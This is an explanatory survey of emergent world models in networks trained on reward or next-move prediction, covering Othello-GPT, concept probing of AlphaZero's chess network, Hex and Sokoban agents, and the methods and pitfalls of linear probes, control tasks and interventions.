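# World models that emerge in agents trained only on reward or next-move prediction

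## What it means for a network to learn something nobody asked for

In machine learning, a world model is information inside a system about the state of an environment, how that state changes, or both, which the system uses to produce its output. Engineers often build one in on purpose. Since about 2021, researchers have also reported world models, or parts of them, in neural networks that had no such component and were trained only to win a game, collect reward or predict the next move. Such information is *unasked content*, meaning that neither the training targets nor the reward specifies it.

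The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes this study and its successor as perhaps the most cited evidence that language models form world models (*LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, 2025).

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. A move is legal only if it encloses at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and every enclosed disc then changes colour. Othello-GPT receives a game as a sequence of square names such as E3, D3, C4. Its input does not include the board, the disc colours, or the fact that E3 lies next to E4. The names are 60 arbitrary symbols, and the four central squares have none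 because they hold discs from the start.

Playing those three moves on a board shows the difficulty. Black's E3 turns the white disc on E4 black. White's D3 turns the black disc on D4 white, and Black's C4 turns it black again. White could now play B4 if D4 were still white, but D4 is black, so B4 is illegal. The legality of the fourth move therefore depends on the disc on D4, a square that does not appear in the list of moves.

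Othello-GPT predicts legal moves almost without error, and the board can be read from its internal numbers. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that a very simple method of reading it is more than 99% accurate from the end of the fourth of eight layers. Reading the discs' colours is more surprising than reading which squares are occupied. As Li and colleagues point out, occupancy follows directly from the moves, since a square that has been played holds a disc for the rest of the game.

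### Layers, activations and training

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear step (such as replacing negative results with zero) and passes the new list on. The weights stay fixed after training, but the numbers the layers compute, called *activations*, differ from input to input and come without labels for what they represent. Othello-GPT has 512 activations per layer for each move in its input. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) examined the chess network of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which has 20 layers of 16,384 activations, or 256 per layer for each square of the board.

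Training adjusts the weights to reduce some measure of error. In next-move prediction, the network receives the first part of a game and assigns a probability to each possible next move. An algorithm then nudges all the weights to raise the probability of the move in the transcript. Li and colleagues did this with 20 million games of random legal moves and, separately, with a much smaller collection of championship games. Random games contain no strategy to learn, so the best prediction spreads its probability over the moves that are legal at that point, even though the training procedure includes no test of legality.

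Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, has no transcript to copy. An agent acts and the environment returns a number. In the set-up of Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, the network outputs a probability for each action together with an estimate *v* of the total reward still to come, with later reward counting for less. Such an estimate is a *value function*. After an action *a*, the weights shift in the direction

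(*g* − *v*) ∇ log *p*(*a*),

where *p*(*a*) is the probability that the network gave to the action, ∇ log *p*(*a*) is the direction in weight space that raises this probability, and *g* is the return that followed. If the network estimated 4 and the agent went on to collect 6, the factor is +2 and the action becomes more likely. Had the agent collected 3, the factor of −1 would make it less likely. The agent gets no account of why the action was good or bad.

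AlphaZero's training has elements of both. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, had the program play against itself and choose each move by tree search, a procedure that tries out continuations and spends most of its effort on those that the network rates well. The network outputs move probabilities **p** and an expected result *v*, and training minimises

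*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖².

Here *z* is the result of the game (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win), **π** is the vector of move probabilities from the search, and the last term keeps the weights θ small. The network thus learns to predict the result of the game and the search's move probabilities.

### Model-based and model-free agents

An agent that searches through possible continuations must work out what follows from each move. If it has a built-in component for this, it is *model-based*. In AlphaZero, the designers supplied that component by giving the search the true rules of chess. Its successor MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), has to learn the component, and its internal states may represent whatever helps to predict later values and moves. The engineers still know where MuZero's model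 is, because they set aside a module for it.

A *model-free* agent has no such module. Training shapes a single network that turns observations, and perhaps a memory of earlier ones, into actions. The label describes only the design, not what the network learns. Guez and colleagues built a general-purpose recurrent network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), and asked whether it might plan anyway. Many definitions of planning require explicit deliberation with a model, which would have ruled this out in advance. The researchers therefore looked for behaviour expected of a planner: coping with unfamiliar puzzles, learning from little data, and doing better with more time to compute.

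Behaviour that looks like planning could have other causes, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set a stricter test in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They say an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. Applying this test means looking inside the network. The test requires prediction but not an explicit world model.

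The phrase "world model" covers two separable things. One is a record of the current state, for example that the disc on D4 is black. The other is a *transition model*, which specifies the state that follows from a state and an action, for example that D4 turns white if White plays on a particular square. Researchers in reinforcement learning usually include transitions in the term, while those who study the insides of language models usually mean only the record. *MetaOthello* (2026) spells out this difference in usage. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) limit their formal criteria to the state and leave the effects of actions for later work.

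The two usages make it easy to read more into a claim than its evidence supports. Othello-GPT must apply the flipping rule in some form to get from a list of moves to a board, but that does not mean it can produce the board that would result from a move nobody has made.

### Probes and interventions

To find out what unlabelled activations contain, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier or regression that takes the activations as input and predicts a variable of their choosing. The network's own weights stay as they were. The commonest kind is the *linear probe*, which uses only a weighted sum:

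*s* = **w** · **z** + *b*,

where **z** is the list of activations and training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*. For a yes-or-no question, the function 1/(1 + e^−*s*) then turns the score into a probability.

Suppose an imaginary layer has two activations, and a probe for "the disc on D4 is black" has **w** = (2, −1) and *b* = 0. In one game the activations are (0.9, 0.2), so the score is 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6 and the probability of black is 0.83. In another game the activations are (0.1, 0.8), so the score is −0.6 and the probability is 0.35, which the probe classifies as "not black".

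Linear probes are restricted to weighted sums because a more elaborate probe might work out the answer by itself. A linear probe cannot detect even a property as simple as "exactly one of these two numbers is large", so if it succeeds on something that depends on the input in a complicated way, such as the colour of an Othello disc, the layers before it must have done most of the computation. Both kinds of probe need a *control*, a comparison that shows how well a probe does when the network has learned nothing relevant. Li and colleagues probed an untrained copy of their network, and Bush and colleagues trained probes on the raw observation.

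Even a probe that beats its controls establishes only a correlation, as McGrath and colleagues say of their own method. The information might be present in the activations without affecting the network's output. An *intervention* tests whether it does by changing activations in the middle of a run. In the toy example, adding (1, −0.5) to the second game's activations changes them to (1.1, 0.3), which raises the score to 1.9 and the probe's probability for black to 0.87. The remaining layers then run on the altered activations. If the network starts to predict moves that are legal only with a black disc on D4, its output depends on the information that the probe found.

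Kenneth Li explained probing and intervention with a parable in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023). A crow outside a window hears two people call out their Othello moves and begins to call legal moves of its own. Someone finds two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill, arranged to match the current board, which corresponds to what a probe finds in the network. A prankster then rearranges the seeds, which corresponds to an intervention, and the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

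### Three networks compared

Much of the evidence comes from AlphaZero, Othello-GPT and DRC agents. The DRC agents play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The three systems differ in what their designers gave them, which limits what can count as a discovery in each.

| | AlphaZero (chess) | Othello-GPT | Sokoban agent |
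|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The full position and the seven before it | The names of the moves so far | The full puzzle board |
| Trained for | The game's result and the search's choice of move | The next move in the transcript | Reward from playing the puzzles |
| True rules available while choosing a move | Yes, inside the search | No | No |
| Claimed to emerge | Human chess concepts, such as king safety | The state of every square | A plan, and part of a transition model |

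AlphaZero's input already contains the positions of the pieces, so finding them in its activations would not be surprising, and its search handles what each move leads to. That leaves concepts about the board as candidates for what the network learned without being asked, though some are better than others. McGrath and colleagues probed for features as specific as forks and pins, and also for the overall score that Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, gives a position. The overall score is a doubtful candidate because it is close to the expected result, which AlphaZero is explicitly trained to predict.

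Othello-GPT is nearly the reverse. It is not given the board and is not trained to win, so the relevant test is whether it has learned to represent the board, not how well it plays.

The Sokoban agent does observe its board, but it is trained to output only the next action and a value estimate, not its later moves. For each square, Bush and colleagues probed the network for the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. An observer can label these directions correctly only after watching the agent play the level to the end. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later examined the weights of such an agent and claim that some of them encode the change in position that each action causes. The table's "part of a transition model" refers to this claim.

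In the information-theoretic sense, nothing can emerge in a network that was not already in its input. McGrath and colleagues concede that a layer can lose information about the input but never add any. They compare an image with an encrypted copy of itself, which holds the same information but is useless to a viewer without the key. On this view, a layer contributes by putting facts in a form that a simple method, such as a linear probe, can extract.

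### Three grades of unasked content

The more a task needs the unasked content, the less surprising it is that a network learns it. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) calls a feature useful for next-move prediction when every optimal predictor has to compute it. In Othello, the disc colours that determine which moves are legal are an example. But a task can require information without requiring it in a form we can read. Li and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on definitions, note that a lookup table from move sequences to boards could handle tic-tac-toe perfectly, and that calling the table a model of the game would be unhelpful. Othello has far too many games for such a table, which makes a compact record of the board more likely but does not prove that there is one.

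Some of what a network learns is helpful for its task but not necessary. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) cites work that looked for player skill, as well as the board state, in chess networks trained on game transcripts. A network can produce legal moves without representing skill, but weak players and masters choose differently, so estimating their strength helps predict the next move. King safety in AlphaZero is plausibly another example, since it helps predict the result. The Sokoban plan may be one too, because the visible board already determines which moves are good, and a large enough table could list them. But for a network of realistic size facing new levels, a plan may be the only practical way to find those moves. In that case, whether content is helpful or indispensable depends on the size of the network.

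The oddest content has no evident use. At most points in an Othello game some discs have no bearing on which moves are legal next, and a network scored only on the next move could ignore them. Othello-GPT represents them anyway, though less accurately than the rest. To explain this, Rofin and colleagues split the training signal that reaches a feature at a given point in the sequence into three parts that add up exactly to the whole:

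- *Direct learning* comes from the error on the very next move.
- *Pre-caching* comes from errors on later moves, because the network can draw on earlier activations when it predicts them.
- *Circuit sharing* arises because the same weights operate at every point in the sequence. Weights that learn to track a square where it matters go on tracking it where it does not.

They first tested the account on a toy task. Each sequence starts with random symbols and continues with whichever symbol was most frequent. Tracking the most frequent symbol doesn't help during the random part, yet ordinary networks do it. Probes found that the feature was most fragile in the random part when the researchers blocked pre-caching and gave early and late positions separate weights. In Othello-GPT, they then estimated how much each part of the signal had contributed to the network's representation of the irrelevant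 squares. The direct part's contribution was indistinguishable from zero (a 95% interval of −4.69 to 2.74 on their scale). Pre-caching (0.55 to 3.05) and circuit sharing (2.93 to 9.91) both pushed the network towards representing those squares.

Information with no evident use therefore often becomes useful later. A disc that is irrelevant now may determine whether a move is legal ten turns later, and pre-caching favours keeping track of it. Circuit sharing, however, can leave information at points where neither the next prediction nor any later one uses it. A probe would read such information just as easily, and only an intervention could show that no output depends on it.

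## Human chess concepts decoded from AlphaZero

Researchers had earlier found human-like concepts in neural networks, but most of those networks had learned from human data, such as photographs sorted into human categories, so the concepts could have come from the data. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, and with its search it played better than any person. McGrath and colleagues used it to test whether concepts like king safety appear in a network that learns chess only from its own play. Their evidence comes almost entirely from decoding, without interventions.

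### A million steps of self-play

The network's 20 layers are residual blocks, each of which copies the previous layer's activations, adds a correction and replaces negative results with zero. The corrections come from convolutions, filters that combine the activations on one square with those on the eight squares around it, so information about a distant piece takes several layers to cross the board. After the last layer, the network splits into two small heads, one for the move probabilities and one for the expected result.

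Training began from random weights. Before each move in a self-play game, the search ran 800 simulations, using the network to evaluate the positions it reached. Each training step adjusted the weights using 4,096 positions from the latest million. Every 1,000 steps, the newest version of the network replaced the one generating the games. McGrath and colleagues trained the network for a million steps and saved intermediate versions, called checkpoints, which they could probe later.

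The probes examine AlphaZero's network without the search, so anything they find is something the network computes in a single pass.

### Turning a chess concept into a probe

In this study, a concept is any function that takes a position and returns a number. "Has the bishop pair" returns 1 if the side to move has a bishop on each colour of square, and 0 otherwise. Other concepts are graded, such as Stockfish's score for king safety, which combines the number and type of pieces attacking the squares around the king, the shelter that pawns provide, and several penalties. McGrath and colleagues took 93 functions from the evaluation code of Stockfish 8, counting variants for each side and phase of the game. They also wrote 116 of their own, which were mostly more specific, with some describing details of pawn structure.

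The positions came from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive. Each probe for a graded concept trained on 100,000 positions, with 30,000 more for tuning and 30,000 for the final test. The data for yes-or-no concepts was balanced between the two answers, which left fewer examples of rare patterns, though never fewer than 50,363.

With 16,384 activations to draw on, a probe can easily fit accidents in its training data. The researchers therefore put a price on its weights. For a graded concept, training chose **w** and *b* to minimise

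(1/*N*) Σ (**w** · **z**ₙ + *b* − *c*ₙ)² + λ(‖**w**‖₁ + |*b*|),

where **z**ₙ holds the activations for position *n*, *c*ₙ is the concept's value there, and ‖**w**‖₁ is the sum of the absolute sizes of the weights. The first term is the average squared error and the second is the price. Such a penalty drives most weights to exactly zero, leaving a "sparse" probe that uses only a small fraction of the activations. The researchers tried prices λ of 0.003, 0.006 and 0.01 for graded concepts, and 0.01 and 0.1 for yes-or-no ones, and kept the best for each probe.

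They scored graded concepts with *r*², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, they rescaled accuracy so that 50% correct counts as 0 and 90% as 0.8.

The probes had two controls. One trained the same kind of probe on the raw input, and the other replaced the concept with random numbers, which no probe could predict. In the 2022 journal version, McGrath and colleagues also point to the untrained network as a baseline. Even random weights spread the 7,616 input numbers over 16,384 activations, which could by itself make a concept easier to fit.

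The researchers repeated this for every concept, layer and checkpoint, and presented the results in what they call what-when-where plots. Each plot shows the probe's score for one concept at every combination of network depth and training time. The raw-input control is along the edge at depth zero, and the untrained network is along the edge at step zero.

### What decodes and what does not

Many of the plots have the same shape. Scores are low at both edges and stay low at every depth until about training step 32,000. After that, they rise steeply over the early layers and level off, typically by layer 10. McGrath and colleagues infer that the later layers either select moves or compute features outside their list of concepts.

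Probes predict Stockfish's total score for a position with an *r*² above 0.75 from layer 10 onwards at 64,000 training steps and later. This is high for such a complicated function, but the score is close to what AlphaZero was trained to predict, so the tactical concepts are better evidence that the network represents things it wasn't trained to predict. Probes could tell with high accuracy whether the side to move can capture the enemy queen, and whether the opponent could give checkmate at once if allowed to move, even though the input lists where the pieces stand but not what they attack.

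The probe's score for mate threats keeps rising through the whole depth of the network. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network calculates at least one move ahead, for its opponent as well as itself. Training would encourage this, because the network must match, in one pass, the move probabilities that the search found by trying out moves. If they are right, AlphaZero's network contains part of a transition model, in addition to the one its designers gave the search. However, a probe's score cannot show whether the network calculates ahead or recognizes typical mating patterns it has stored.

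An analysis that used no chess labels provides some support. It compressed each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns and displayed them on the board. One pattern in the first layer marked diagonal moves of up to three squares, and later layers extended this range. Another, in layer 3, tracked how many enemy pieces could reach each square. Most patterns in the later layers remain unexplained.

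Other concepts decoded poorly. The number of pawns on the same colour of square as a player's own bishop scored low even at its best, and a few concepts stayed near zero throughout. Pawn concepts were over-represented among the failures, possibly because there are more pawns than any other kind of piece and the penalty on weights limits a sparse probe to using a few places at once.

The probe's penalty also makes the comparison with the raw input harder to interpret. Each side's piece total was decodable everywhere, including from the input, but the difference between the two totals became decodable only after training. Yet both totals are weighted sums of the input, so their difference is too, and a linear probe without the penalty could have read it from the input exactly. Training made this information more compact but did not make it newly available to a linear probe. For other simple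 concepts, a gain over the input control can likewise mean only that the information became more compact. This explanation is much less plausible for a mate threat, which depends on the relations among many pieces.

For a few concepts, the probe's score peaks early in the network and then drops. In well-trained versions, this happens with Stockfish's ratings for threats and for imbalance, which compares the mix of pieces on each side. Either the network discards the information after using it, or later layers encode it in a form that a linear probe misses. Probing only the last layer would therefore underestimate what the network computes.

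Some of the probes' errors may reflect real differences in how AlphaZero and Stockfish evaluate a position, though McGrath and colleagues expect most to be failures of the probe. They examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was most wrong. In all 12 where the probe was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such captures because its search automatically looks deeper during exchanges. AlphaZero's search does not, so it is more useful for its network to take them into account.

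### The order in which concepts appear

The burst of learning around step 32,000 comes early, about 3% of the way through training. To see how it relates to AlphaZero's judgement, McGrath and colleagues reversed the direction of prediction and estimated the network's value output *v* from the concepts:

*v* ≈ tanh(**w** · **c** + *b*),

where **c** lists the concept values for a position and tanh squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1. They fitted the weights afresh at each checkpoint. When **c** held only differences in piece counts, the weights approached the values that beginners learn (a rook is worth about five pawns, a queen about nine) after 128,000 steps.

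"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" also uses a regression to predict AlphaZero's value output from six of Stockfish's broader scores. Material became predictive at about 16,000 training steps. King safety, mobility and threats followed from 32,000 steps onward, around the time when probes began to find many of these concepts in the activations. Space, a measure of safe squares behind a player's own lines, became predictive late and contributed little. The regression doesn't use the activations, so it cannot show that the network computes king safety to reach its value. But the similar timing of the regression and probe results makes a coincidence less likely.

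AlphaZero's opening play changed in the same period. For the first 25,000 training steps, the network spread its probability almost evenly over all opening moves. By 60,000 steps, it gave 80% of the probability to four standard replies to the king's pawn opening, up from 20%. Human play developed in the opposite direction, from nearly always using the same first move in the oldest recorded games to using a wider range of openings.

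Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the study, compared checkpoints by reading 100 games from each pairing before he saw the other results. He judged that the version at 16,000 training steps had only a crude grasp of material, which the version at 32,000 steps exploited. He thought the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety. The regression results show the same order, with material learned before king safety.

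Kramnik also suspected that AlphaZero learned tactics before long-term positional play. To test this, the researchers had versions saved during training play 1,000 games from tactical openings and 1,000 from quiet ones. The version at 64,000 steps beat the version at 32,000 by an estimated 365 Elo rating points in the tactical games and 343 in the quiet ones. The next doubling of training added 152 and 123 points. The differences between tactical and quiet games are small, and the researchers describe them as circumstantial evidence.

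A second training run from different random weights produced very similar what-when-where plots, so the pattern does not depend on one set of starting weights. Opening choices varied more between runs. After the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening, two of four runs gave about 90% of the probability to one reply, and the other two gave nearly as much to a different one. Chess theory rates the two replies as roughly equal, so neither gave a clear advantage during training. When each concept appears depends on the training settings, such as how often a newer network takes over generating games.

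### Limits of the decoding

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe for "can capture the queen" might be detecting something that usually accompanies it. Testing on new positions does not help if the two occur together there as well. Changing the board is an imperfect remedy because chess concepts are entangled. If the enemy queen is shielding its king from attack, for example, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check and alters many other concepts. Changing the activations directly avoids this problem but may push the network into states that never occur in play, where its output may mean little.

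The incomplete reconstruction is also hard to interpret, because there is no threshold of *r*² above which a concept counts as present. Suppose the network marks a capturable queen with a positive activation on the queen's square. A sparse probe may keep weights only for squares where queens are often captured, and so score below 1 even though the network encodes all the information. A low score for "threats" may instead mean that AlphaZero weights individual threats differently from Stockfish, whose evaluation is used as the ground truth.

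People also chose the concepts and the positions. Because the positions came from one fixed set of human games, any change in a probe's score must come from the network and not from the positions. But AlphaZero trained on its own games, which differ from human ones, and the probes could find only concepts that chess programmers had already written down. Two further studies address some of these limits, one by testing whether an agent can use what its network represents and the other by searching for concepts without human labels.

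### Representation and use in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a hexagonal grid, where the pieces stay for the rest of the game. Each player tries to join two opposite edges with an unbroken chain. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied an AlphaZero agent for the 9 by 9 board at 21 points in its training. They chose nine patterns that human players learn, such as the *bridge*, in which a player can connect two pieces by filling either of the two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one cell, the player takes the other.

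For each pattern, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards with and without it and trained linear probes on every layer. As a stricter control than a comparison with the raw input, they scrambled the boards by moving each cell's contents to another cell in a fixed random scheme, which preserved all the information but destroyed its meaning in Hex. They trained probes on the network's activations for these scrambled boards and subtracted the resulting accuracy. Most patterns still decoded well after this correction. Two patterns involving ladders, which are races along an edge of the board, were easy to detect even on scrambled boards, so high probe accuracy on those two was weak evidence about what the network had learned.

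The researchers then tested whether the agent could use the patterns. For each pattern, they built 100 boards on which the agent would win if it gave the correct replies and lose otherwise. By the end of training, the agent could use all the patterns that help to connect pieces.

The trained agent did worse with *dead cells*, empty cells that cannot affect the result whoever fills them. A good player never wastes a move on one, but the agent did so in a quarter of the tests, and probing showed that it represented dead cells less well than most other patterns. Lovering and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero has no reason to avoid a wasted move if the outcome stays the same. Its training scores only the result, so it can fail to learn a concept well, even one that matters to human players, if ignoring that concept doesn't lose games.

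The order of learning in Hex suggests that the concepts originate in the search. The agent began to pass the tests with search before its network could pass them alone, and its play began to improve before the probes' accuracy did. According to the researchers, the search finds how to handle a pattern, and the network learns this by training to match the search's choices. The network could instead have learned to value the patterns first and then guided the search towards them.

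The word "discovers" may be too strong. The test boards are close to decided, and a search that knows the rules can find a winning reply by trying moves, without any general concept of a bridge. In that case, the finding shows only that good moves came before a decodable concept, a weaker claim that fits the way AlphaZero trains.

The Hex network learned which cells on the board are neighbours. AlphaZero's chess network has neighbouring squares built in through its convolutions, but this network receives the board as a plain list of cells, with nothing to indicate which ones touch. Lovering and colleagues compared the first-layer weights attached to each cell. By the 15th of 20 checkpoints, the cells with the most similar weights were almost exactly the true neighbours. This knowledge began to appear about halfway through training, after play had started to improve, so the agent did not first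 learn the board's geometry and then build tactics on it.

The tests of use still do not fully connect what the network represents to how the agent plays. Lovering and colleagues did not check whether the agent fails on the boards where its network misses the pattern. They also acknowledge that a single rule, "interrupt the chain that is about to win", could cover all their winning tests. But the agent's scores differed between patterns, which suggests that the patterns matter separately to some degree.

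### Concepts that do not come from human play

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, returned to chess and started from AlphaZero's preferences instead of a list of human concepts. When the search examines a position, it favours one line of play and rejects others. The researchers looked for a direction **v** in a layer's activations that separates the two:

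minimise ‖**v**‖₁ subject to **v** · **z**⁺ₜ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻ₜ at every step *t*,

where **z**⁺ₜ are the activations *t* moves into the favoured line and **z**⁻ₜ those at the same point in a rejected one. Minimising the weights again favours a sparse answer. The direction found this way might correspond to something AlphaZero tries to bring about, such as more active pieces. Reversing the inequality finds things it tries to prevent. To concentrate on advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves.

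They first checked a version of the method on labelled human concepts. As part of this check, they took puzzles grouped by strategic theme, shifted the network's activations slightly towards the theme's direction, and let it choose a move. The network found more of the listed solutions than it had without the shift. The gain was largest for directions that had best separated positions with and without the theme. This is evidence that directions associated with human concepts influence AlphaZero's moves, but it covers only the labelled themes, not the new concepts. A stricter test would also check that strengthening one theme leaves puzzles on other themes unaffected.

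Schut and colleagues kept a new direction as a concept only if it could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on less than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of these examples and tested it on others. The student learned more from concept examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. The search for usable concepts and suitable students eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

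The other filter was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network, then counted the independent directions each set of activations spanned. In the last layer before the network splits, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857, although the raw positions were about equally varied. The researchers kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games consistently reconstructed it better than directions from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. The filter compares AlphaZero's representations of two sets of games, so it measures only indirectly what strong human players know.

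The leading grandmasters Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave then tried to learn the concepts. Each attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The numbers of puzzles below are calculated from the reported percentages and totals.

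| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together, the four solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 52 after. All of them improved, one by a single puzzle. The researchers note that the two sets of puzzles were different and may have differed in difficulty. There was also no comparison group that practised on ordinary positions, as there had been for the student network, so some of the gain could reflect growing familiarity with AlphaZero's style. The preprint calls the improvement notable. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), says more cautiously that the results "suggest an improvement".

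The concepts are hard to name briefly. One combined improving the placement of a player's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn advance and then retreated the bishop, whereas the grandmaster had moved it to its final square at once. The pawn advance created a small weakness that made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster matched AlphaZero on none of the concept's four puzzles before the lesson and on two of four afterwards.

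Another concept was giving up material for space. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on this concept before being taught it, but missed the move in a new puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that people give more weight to material and king safety than AlphaZero does, and that people may need more examples to learn this concept. They also note that their method looks for one linear direction per plan, although a plan may draw on several concepts.

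## What a successful probe does and does not show

A probe can read mate threats from AlphaZero's activations. Four more conditions must hold before we can conclude that the network represents mate threats and uses them to choose moves. The network, rather than the probe, must compute the threats, and it must have learned to do so in training. The probe must be reading mate threats rather than something that tends to accompany them. The later layers must use the information the probe reads. The probe can score well even when any one of these conditions is false. Most of the tests for them come from research on language networks, but they also apply to networks that play games.

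### The probe may do the computing

A flexible enough probe can learn a task by itself from any activations that preserve the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much this matters. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech, from a set of 45 tags, using the activations of ELMo, an early language network. They then created a *control task* by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one fixed tag from the same set, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can do well on the control task only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

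| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the one with 1,000 hidden units memorises random tags nearly as well, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the same kind of probe did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Shrinking the hidden layer helped, but randomly switching off units during training, then the most popular way to limit a probe's capacity, did not do so reliably.

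*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, still presents selectivity as the baseline for probes. *Pareto Probing* (2020) makes the related point that results are easy to game unless researchers weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind selectivity, that a network's activations cannot encode random labels. A random tag still depends on the word, so activations that identify the word contain enough information to look up the tag. A high control score therefore shows that the probe could have memorised the real task, but not that it did. Lovering and colleagues used scrambled boards for a similar purpose in Hex.

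### An untrained network may do as well

Even a simple probe that fails on the raw input can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. The exclusive-or of two bits *a* and *b* is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No linear probe can read it from the bits. For any score *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *c*, the scores for (0,0) and (1,1) have the same sum as those for (0,1) and (1,0). A working probe would need the first two scores below its threshold and the other two above it, so the sums would have to differ.

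A single layer removes the obstacle. If relu is the step that replaces negative numbers with zero, then

*a* xor *b* = relu(*a* + *b*) − 2 relu(*a* + *b* − 1).

With zero, one and two bits on, the first unit outputs 0, 1 and 2 respectively and the second outputs 0, 0 and 1, so the formula gives 0, 1 and 0.

Random weights can also make the exclusive-or of *a* and *b* available to a linear probe. For example, a unit that computes relu(0.7*a* + 0.4*b* − 0.5), with weights chosen arbitrarily, outputs 0.2 when only *a* is on, 0.6 when both are on, and 0 otherwise. If the layer also passes on *a* and *b*, as AlphaZero's residual blocks pass on their inputs, a linear probe can compute 2*a* + *b* − 5 × (the unit's output), which equals the exclusive-or in all four cases. A layer with enough random units does not need to pass on the bits, because there are only four possible inputs and a probe that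 can weight four independent numbers can produce any labelling of them.

The number of random units this trick needs grows quickly with the number of bits. Twenty bits have more than a million possible patterns, and a probe would need about that many random units to fit every labelling. An untrained network could therefore plausibly match a trained one on features that combine a few inputs, but it is less likely to do so on features that depend on a long history.

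The remedy is to probe an untrained copy, as McGrath and colleagues did with AlphaZero's first checkpoint. But a probe can score similarly on trained and untrained networks while relying on different information. Hewitt and Liang probed a version of ELMo in which the layers that combine words had random weights. A linear probe named parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, against 96.6% for ELMo's trained second layer, but selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained version and 31.4 for the trained layer. Hewitt and Liang attribute the gap to the probe relying more on recognising individual words in the untrained version, while the trained layer offered something closer to the part of speech itself.

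### Information can be present and unused

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every main verb in the training data was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes could still tell past from present in other sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They did about equally well on networks trained on mixed tenses.

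Much of this information came from the networks' initial word representations, which were pretrained on other text. With random initial representations, accuracy fell to 61–64%, again with little difference between the two kinds of training data. Comparing the trained network with an untrained copy would not have revealed this. The better control was a network trained on the same task, but with data that made the information unnecessary.

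In a second experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, the network only had to compare the first letters of two strings. They inserted the letter *c* at random into half the strings. Probes could detect the *c* well above chance, although it had no bearing on the answer. Networks with fewer activations retained less of this irrelevant information, which suggests that networks retain it partly because they have spare capacity.

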